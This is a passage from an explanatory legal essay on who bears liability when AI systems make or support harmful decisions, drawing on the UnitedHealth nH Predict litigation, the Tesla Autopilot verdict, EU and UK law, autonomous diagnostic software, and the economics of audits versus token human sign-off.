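UnitedHealth also argued that the patients should have finished Medicare's four-stage appeals process before suing. Tunheim excused them from this, in part because of two allegations he had to accept as true at that stage. The patients alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever someone won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the end, so that no case ever reached a court.

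The complaint's best-known figure is a 90 percent error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that the patients say were reversed. They also say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Like the KFF figures on Medicare Advantage, these reversals are weak evidence about the denials that nobody appealed. In *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth denies the alleged error rate and the claim that staff had to follow the program or lose their jobs.

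The most important decision since then is the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026), which settled what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over.

| Subject | Must produce | Need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| **The program** | How it works, its goals, who developed it, and whether it was meant to supplant physicians' decisions | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
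| **Money** | Projected savings on care after hospital stays, and papers on buying naviHealth for that purpose | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| **Staff** | Evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| **Oversight** | Records and members of its internal AI Review Board, and government investigations into this use of AI | Internal investigations into other algorithms and AI tools |

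The magistrate judge left for later whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, but she recognised that a physician's signature does not settle the matter. Staff records would support UnitedHealth if they showed that physicians were free to depart from the program's estimate and often did, and would support the patients if they showed that staff were disciplined for patients' long stays. She also cited a Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Stricter review by people could also have caused that rise, so it doesn't show on its own what the program did.

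*Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (Hunton Andrews Kurth, National Law Review, 2026) argues that the court's reasoning applies to other kinds of insurance. It suggests that an unreasonable denial based on AI output, with little or no human review, might be evidence of bad faith.

The parties still dispute the patients' theory of loss. According to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, the patients paid premiums for a review process that UnitedHealth replaced with nH Predict, and would not have paid as much had they known. On that theory, a patient could have a claim even if the denial was correct. UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a regulator has on file, and the patients objected that it was too late.

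No court has yet found that UnitedHealth did anything wrong, and as of September none had certified a class. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gives the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other members. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

### The moral crumple zone

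In *Lokken*, the company's defence is that people made the decisions. Critics of human oversight worry that those people may be blamed if the defence succeeds, a problem the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what went wrong.

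The fatal crash of Uber's self-driving test car in 2018 fits this description in part. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, although federal investigators later criticised the company's safety practices, including how it supervised its drivers. The driver had been watching television and was partly to blame, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

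Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that companies can create this result deliberately. A person may be in the loop because the product needs one to work, because someone has to watch for malfunctions, or because the person's presence protects the developer legally. A developer writes a manual that tells users to supervise the system constantly, and refers to the manual in its warranty and terms of use. When the system fails, the user has usually broken an instruction, which the developer can blame for the failure. Developers can also sell a model to a hospital on terms that cap their liability or require the hospital to cover their losses, and courts rarely strike down such terms.

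It is harder for an injured person to prove that a model had a defect than that a driver looked away, because proving a defect takes experts and access to records that the developer controls. If the claim against the developer fails and the user can't pay, the victim bears the loss. Tschider therefore proposes a law that would move responsibility to the humans outside the loop, meaning the people who design, test and govern the system.

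Tschider's main example was Tesla, which tells drivers in its manuals to keep their hands on the wheel and always be ready to take over from its driver-assistance software. Tschider predicted that the crash lawsuits then pending would probably fail.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury reached the opposite verdict in August 2025 in a case about a Tesla crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, and while he was bent down looking for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

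McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, noting that he had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed some of the claims but let a jury hear the allegations that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of its risks. Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that she wrote that McGee's admission didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The warning claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen. An instruction to stay alert therefore protects a company less if the company has given users reason to believe that the system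 will cope, or has put the instruction where few people will see it.

The jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, and valued the losses of Angulo and of Benavides Leon's estate at about $129 million. Under Florida law, each party normally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

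McGee had settled with the victims separately and was not a defendant, but the jury still assigned him a share of the responsibility, which reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million. In states where a victim can collect the whole sum from any one responsible party, Tesla might have had to pay all $129 million and then try to recover part of it from McGee. That rule would matter a great deal to a patient harmed by a doctor and a model together if only the doctor or only the model's developer could afford to pay.

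The results differed partly because of who the victims were. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that an earlier jury had cleared Tesla in a case about a driver who had been drinking, and that *Benavides* was the first of these trials over a fatal crash with a third-party victim. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not bought the car, agreed to any terms or looked away from the road. Patients are in a similar position because they don't sign the licence between a hospital and the developer of its software. That licence can determine which company eventually pays, but it can't normally take away the patient's own claim.

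Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car. The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

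The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the $200 million has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That finding doesn't by itself rule out punitive damages, since a company can behave very badly and still contribute less to a crash than the driver did. The size of the award is easier to attack. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

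Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict on November 9 (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). If Tesla wins outright, the victims will keep only what McGee agreed to pay, and Tschider's prediction will seem more accurate than it did after the trial.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Despite the crumple zone, there is a good case for having a named person sign. Crootof and colleagues list accountability among the purposes a human in the loop can serve. A doctor who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to read the file. A patient who sues the doctor has to show what a competent doctor would have done, which is a familiar question, and doesn't have to explain how a model works. The doctor has a licence that a state board can take away, and usually insurance. Because of vicarious liability, the doctor's signature can also let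 the patient recover money from the employer.

These benefits depend on the doctor being able to do the job. Holding a doctor responsible for 500 files a day might make them refuse the work, but they still wouldn't have time to read every file. Vicarious liability moves most of the financial cost to the employer, but a criminal conviction or the loss of a licence stays with the individual. Blaming the individual can also reduce the employer's incentive to fix the conditions that led to the mistake.

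A proposal from October 2026 would tie fault to control. In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), Silva Urdaneta argues that a court should ask whether the person had a material capacity to control the process and whether they used it. The paper compares Spain and France and sets four conditions for control. The table applies these conditions to two of the insurer's doctors and to McGee, as an illustration outside those two countries.

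| Condition | Doctor with the file and ten minutes | Doctor signing 100 denials with one click | McGee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to relevant information** | Yes | No, only a list | Yes, through the windscreen |
| **Understanding of how the system works** | Yes, if the insurer has explained its weaknesses | Probably not | Doubtful, since he expected it to avoid the collision |
| **A real possibility of disagreeing** | Yes | No, without time to find a reason | Yes, if he watched the road |
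| **Power to intervene** | Yes | Formally | Yes, with the brake |

On this test, the doctor with ten minutes is at fault for failing to read the file. McGee had most of what he needed and didn't use it, but he misunderstood Autopilot, which is the condition Tesla could have done most about. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, roughly what the proposal would suggest. The doctor with the batch had almost no control over the individual decisions, but that shouldn't excuse the doctor completely, because it is wrong for anyone to sign that they reviewed 100 files when they know they didn't, whatever their working conditions.

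Silva Urdaneta adds two limits. Poor oversight is not enough for liability unless it caused the harm, although the loss-of-chance doctrine may help the victim. And if the person who signed lacked control, responsibility doesn't pass automatically to the deployer or the developer. The court has to find out who controlled the relevant conditions. In the batch case, that would probably be the insurer, which decided how many doctors to employ and what their screens showed. It might be the developer if it had hidden a known fault in reading scanned pages.

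All of this is hard to prove. Silva Urdaneta treats traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards what happened, as evidence of control rather than a condition of it. A patient has to rely on the insurer's own records of the review, and if the insurer kept none, the patient may have no evidence beyond the name at the bottom of a letter.

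## Liability when no person decides

If an insurer's model denies coverage without human review, the patient has no doctor to sue. An employer is liable for its employees' carelessness, but software isn't an employee, and a court can't ask whether it behaved as a competent doctor would have. The patient can sue the company that used the model or the company that made it, but sometimes neither will be liable.

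### The company that used the model

Deployers have tried to blame the system. In 2024, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told a grieving passenger to apply for a discount after the flight, although the airline's rules did not allow this. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Under Colorado's 2026 act, using an automated system is likewise no defence to a claim under state or federal law.

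The deployer can be liable for its own carelessness, such as in choosing a model, testing it, setting its threshold or monitoring it. If a health insurer installs an update without testing it and the model's error rate rises from 2 to 5 percent, the update causes 60 percent of the errors. A patient with a wrong denial can then argue that the update probably caused it. If the rate had risen only to 3 percent, the update would account for a third of the errors, and the patient would have to show what went wrong in that case.

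A deployer can also owe money without having been careless. An insurer must pay for any treatment the policy covers, however a mistaken denial arose. In the EU, a company that breaks the GDPR's rules on automated decisions must compensate people for the resulting damage unless it proves that it was not responsible. But a patient seeking compensation for injury usually has to prove negligence, and even a well-tested and well-monitored model will make some mistakes.

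### Product liability in the EU

A claim against the developer usually relies on product liability. The injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. American courts have disagreed about whether software on its own is a product. That question didn't arise in *Benavides* because a car is clearly a product.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product. It applies to products that companies first supply or put into use after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985. Many articles give the date as December 9 because that was in the original text until the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May.

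Member states must write the directive into their own law. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft as of December 4. Britain may follow the EU. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, has proposed similar treatment for software and AI. Its consultation runs until January 14, 2027.

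According to the recitals, or explanatory preamble, of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, even if customers only use the software over the internet. A company that builds a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, and this could include an insurer that wrote its own model. A hospital that retrained a model it had bought might become one if the change increased the risk in a way the developer had not foreseen.

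A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong answer doesn't prove a defect. Suppose a program that reads brain scans clears two patients who both have a bleed. It missed the first because it skips every image in a certain file format, and the second because the bleed was too faint for any available program to find. The first patient probably has a claim, and the second probably does not.

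Proving a defect is hard when the developer holds the records. Under the directive, a patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

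A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. A software developer can't use this defence if its own update caused the defect, or if it failed to supply an update needed for safety while it still could.

The directive also makes it harder for a manufacturer to shift liability onto a careless person. If a defect and someone else's carelessness together cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim the same compensation as it otherwise would, though it can try to recover part of the money from the other person afterwards. Under that rule, the driver's 67 percent share of the blame in *Benavides* would not have reduced the compensation Tesla owed. The victim's own fault can still reduce the compensation, but the manufacturer can't reduce it by contract.

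### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. Under its recitals, financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. A patient can claim compensation if a defective program wrongly sends them home with a bleed. The directive gives no claim to a rejected job applicant, a family that loses its benefits or a patient who has to pay for a blood test.

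Liability is less clear if an insurer's model wrongly refuses to cover an operation and the patient's health gets worse. The patient has suffered a personal injury, but the developer could argue that the software only decided who would pay. No court has applied the new definition of a defect to such a case.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed another law that might have helped some of these people. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes the proposal, which covered claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. If a bank ignored its duty to monitor a lending model and the model wrongly rejected an applicant, this presumption would have required the bank to prove that proper monitoring would not have changed the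 decision. Without the presumption, the applicant has to prove that it would have. National law would still have decided whether the applicant's financial loss counted as damage.

A European Parliament committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission said it expected to withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It formally did so in October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals*, 2025). Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, concludes that liability remains a matter for national law, apart from areas such as defective products where the EU has common rules. If the same software rejects applicants in two countries, they could therefore face different rules of proof.

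The table shows who would probably pay in four cases where no person judged the decision, assuming the patient can sue under the directive and for negligence.

| What happened | Who probably pays |
|---|---|
| An insurer installed an update without testing it, and a patient became seriously ill after a wrong denial | The insurer |
| A scan reader skipped images because of a hidden fault, and a patient was injured | The developer, and the hospital too if it should have noticed |
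| A model wrongly refused a $350 blood test, and the patient stayed healthy | The insurer, but only the $350 |
| A well-tested scan reader missed an unusual case, and the patient was injured | Perhaps nobody |

### Dividing fault between developer and deployer

When the developer and the deployer could both have prevented a mistake, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing liability according to where the problem came from and whether the developer keeps updating the system. Its example is a car park that uses cameras to read number plates. If the country changes the design of its plates, the developer should be responsible for updating the software. If drivers use fake plates, the car park's operator should bear the loss. If a system keeps learning from its users, and the users manipulate it, the developer and the deployer should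 share the liability.

At the insurer, the proposal would make the developer responsible for how the model handles a new drug, and the insurer responsible if surgeons learned which phrases got favorable results from the model. But the deployer may be the only party that knows about an outside change. If a nearby children's hospital closes, a general hospital's scan reader may suddenly receive many more scans of children. The proposal would make the developer liable, although only the hospital could see the change.

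Under Colorado's act, a court hearing a discrimination lawsuit divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to.

Suppose a court awards $300,000 to a job applicant and finds the developer of a screening tool 70 percent at fault and the employer 30 percent. The developer owes $210,000 and the employer $90,000. The act does not make either company pay the other's share. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the applicant collects only $90,000 unless another state law makes the employer pay the rest. Under the EU directive, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies liable for the defect.

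The act also restricts the indemnity, a contract term Tschider criticises, under which a customer covers the developer's losses if someone sues. The act voids any clause that protects a company from liability for its own part in a discriminatory decision (Dupree and Bates, 2026, *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*), so the developer in the example could not pass its $210,000 on to the employer. It could still enforce an indemnity if it had supplied the documentation the act requires and the employer had used the screening tool for another purpose, such as choosing whom to dismiss. Both companies can still buy insurance.

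These rules apply only to discrimination. If the insurer's model wrongly denied requests from all groups of patients alike, the act would not help a court divide the blame. The act also exempts many insurers from its other duties. Insurers covered by Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as complying in their insurance business, and most health insurers are exempt from the requirements for notices and human review because a federal health privacy law covers them. A real health insurer might therefore avoid duties that the invented one would have, but it would still have to obey the laws against discrimination.

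### Self-driving cars in Britain

British law on self-driving cars names a responsible company before any accident happens. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone who sits in the car and could take control while an authorised self-driving feature is driving. This person commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light, but can still be guilty of offences unrelated to how the car drives, such as being drunk.

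The protection ends if the car asks the person to take over and they don't do so within the allotted time, unless the car then breaks certain safety requirements. It also doesn't apply if the person deliberately tampers with the equipment so that the feature works where it shouldn't. In court, the person has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time.

According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, every authorised vehicle must have a company, called an "authorised self-driving entity", that takes over responsibility for how it drives. A vehicle that can travel with nobody in charge must also have a licensed operator. Penalties for companies include fines and licence suspension, according to Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation*. A company that gives false safety information can face criminal charges if someone dies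 or is seriously injured as a result.

An older act from 2018 covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the victim can claim from the car's insurer without proving that anyone was negligent. After paying the victim, the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

That route may be closed to people injured by London's first robotaxis. Since September 3, 2026, Uber's customers have been able to book cars that use software from the British company Wayve, with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel. Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London* reports that the driver keeps legal responsibility for the journey. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) concludes that the 2018 rule probably doesn't apply, because it covers only vehicles that nobody has to monitor. An injured pedestrian would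 then have to prove that the driver was careless or the car defective. The safety driver may prevent some crashes, but victims of the remaining ones could find it harder to get compensation than if the car had no safety driver.

Many parts of the 2024 act are not yet in force, and the government plans to have the full rules in place in late 2027.

### An eye test that no doctor reads

In medicine, a developer can accept responsibility voluntarily, but otherwise doctors bear it. According to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, American physicians are liable for malpractice whether or not they used AI, and no federal statute generally requires AI companies to share the responsibility.

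LumineticsCore tests people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the photographs first. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018 under the name IDx-DR. In the main trial, it detected 87 percent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others.

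In a group of 1,000 patients with the same rates as that trial, about 240 would have the disease and the software would miss about 31 of them. If the software performed as its maker had promised, those misses would probably not count as defects. The clinic's doctor would not have been careless to rely on an authorised test, so some of the 31 patients might have nobody to claim compensation from.

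The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry suitable insurance. Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore, supports this policy. In *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, the company welcomes the idea that responsibility for liability sets autonomous systems apart. Its founder, the eye doctor Michael Abràmoff, has said that the company carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for the software's diagnoses. The company's *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations, and costs* (2023) announced a study by Abràmoff and researchers from Stanford and Harvard, which lists malpractice among the largest concerns about autonomous AI.

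A company that accepts malpractice liability for its diagnostic software may not have to pay every patient whom the software fails. It could argue, as a doctor could, that missing a hard case isn't automatically negligent. The company would be responsible only for the diagnosis, so the clinic would still be liable if its staff used the test on patients for whom it was not authorised, or forgot to pass on a referral. A clinic that wants protection needs an indemnity in its contract, because the company's public statements may not be binding in court.

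### Audits as evidence

A company that relies on automated decisions can use its audits to show that it took reasonable care. The insurer's quarterly audit costs about $84,000 in reviewers' time, and it uncovered the scanning fault behind 7,200 errors a quarter. That is less than $12 per error, so an insurer that skipped the audit would look careless under Learned Hand's test.

The same audit can be used against the insurer. Suppose the panel reports the fault in January and the insurer doesn't repair it until June. In the meantime, the model makes about 560 more of these errors every week, and each affected patient can show that the insurer knew about the fault. That makes negligence much easier to prove, and a jury may add punitive damages. In Colorado, a company that breaks the automated decisions act normally has 60 days to correct the violation before the attorney general sues, but the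 attorney general doesn't have to allow this time if the company broke the act knowingly.

Opponents in lawsuits often obtain a company's internal documents. The court in *Lokken* ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of its AI Review Board. Companies sometimes commission audits through their lawyers to keep the reports confidential, but doing so protects the lawyers' advice and not the underlying facts.

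A company might conclude that it is legally safer not to test or audit its AI system. Colorado's act unintentionally rewards this, because a developer must tell its customers about a system's "known" limitations, and a developer that tests less knows of fewer limitations. The EU directive has a similar gap. A court presumes a defect if a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence it has, but a company that never audited its system has no audit to disclose.

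Not knowing about a defect is still a weak defence. Negligence covers defects that a reasonable company would have discovered, as well as those the company knew about. Under the directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but its own lack of knowledge is not enough. A court may also presume a defect if a developer ignored a safety rule meant to prevent the injury. Such rules could include the AI Act's monitoring duty once it applies.

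In U.S. federal court, a victim generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company had been negligent, though many courts still admit the report that led to the repair. A lender that tests itself for discrimination, for example by sending in pairs of similar mock applicants, can also keep the results out of a credit discrimination case if it corrects what it finds. This protection doesn't cover a review of existing loan files, which is the kind of audit that would find wrong decisions. Extending it to such reviews would reduce the legal risk of auditing, but the people harmed would lose some of their best evidence. A compromise would protect only companies that reopened the affected cases.

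### How insurers treat AI risk

Companies and doctors often expect their own insurance to cover these claims. In an American Medical Association survey described in Covington's *AI brings new insurance concerns for healthcare providers* (2023), physicians' main concern about AI tools was whether their malpractice policies covered them. In AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, the legal scholar Nicholson Price advises physicians to check with their insurers.

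Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, which produces text or images, to general liability policies. These were written by Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording for the industry. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for almost any use of AI, intended for policies that cover professional mistakes and company directors. Verisk's exclusions might not affect a model that only scores each request, but they could apply if a chatbot wrote the denial letter.

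Insurers worry that many customers could claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a year. The average cost is $10 million a year. If the claims are unrelated, the total will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the hospitals use the same software and one fault affects them all, there is a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion loss. The average is still $10 million, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve, and it will charge for that or refuse to cover them.

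Pricing is also difficult because there have been few claims to learn from. Specialist insurers measure the model instead. Since 2025, the company Armilla has sold insurance through Lloyd's of London that can pay out if a model performs much worse than when Armilla assessed it, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent. Such a policy needs something like a periodic audit to show that accuracy has fallen.

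Insurance can encourage or discourage audits, depending on its terms. A company with full cover and a fixed premium saves nothing by preventing errors. Insurers can restore the incentive to prevent them by charging less to companies with good audits or by making companies pay part of each claim.

### When a token signature costs less than an audit

A company choosing between human sign-off and an audit will consider how each affects its own costs. Suppose a model's errors cause $100,000 of harm a day, and the company would be liable for all of it if the model decided alone. The company could pay people $10,000 a day to sign every decision without reading it, which would prevent no errors but move 60 percent of the liability to the signers. It could instead spend $15,000 a day on an audit that prevented a quarter of the harm.

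| Arrangement | Daily cost to the company | Daily cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| **Model alone** | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Token sign-off** | $10,000 + $40,000 = $50,000 | $10,000 + $100,000 = $110,000 |
| **Audit** | $15,000 + $75,000 = $90,000 | $15,000 + $75,000 = $90,000 |
| **Both** | $25,000 + $30,000 = $55,000 | $25,000 + $75,000 = $100,000 |

The audit is best for society, but token sign-off is much cheaper for the company. Once the company has the signatures, it bears only 40 percent of the harm, so it has little reason to add an audit, which would save it $10,000 a day and cost $15,000.

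Employers usually pay for their employees' faults. If the signers are employees, vicarious liability moves their 60 percent back to the company, and token sign-off costs it $110,000 a day, more than any of the other three options. The company prefers token sign-off to the audit only if the signatures move more than 20 percent of the liability away from it. That is unlikely with salaried staff, but it could happen if the signers are independent contractors with their own insurance, or if they work for a customer, as a hospital's doctors do when they use a developer's software. A driver who has to supervise a self-driving car is in a similar position.

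Even without any signers, the company may not choose the audit, because many victims never claim. The audit saves the company a quarter of what it would otherwise pay victims, so it pays for itself only if victims recover more than 60 percent of their losses. If they recover 70 percent, the model alone costs the company $70,000 a day, and the model with the audit costs $67,500. But if the audit's findings helped more victims win, and they recovered 75 percent, the company would pay $71,250 a day with the audit, more than it would pay without it.

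Patients in Medicare Advantage appealed only 11.7 percent of denials. If victims recovered a similar share of their losses, the audit would save the company about $2,900 a day and cost $15,000. Liability alone would not lead such a company to audit its model, so a regulator would have to require the audit.
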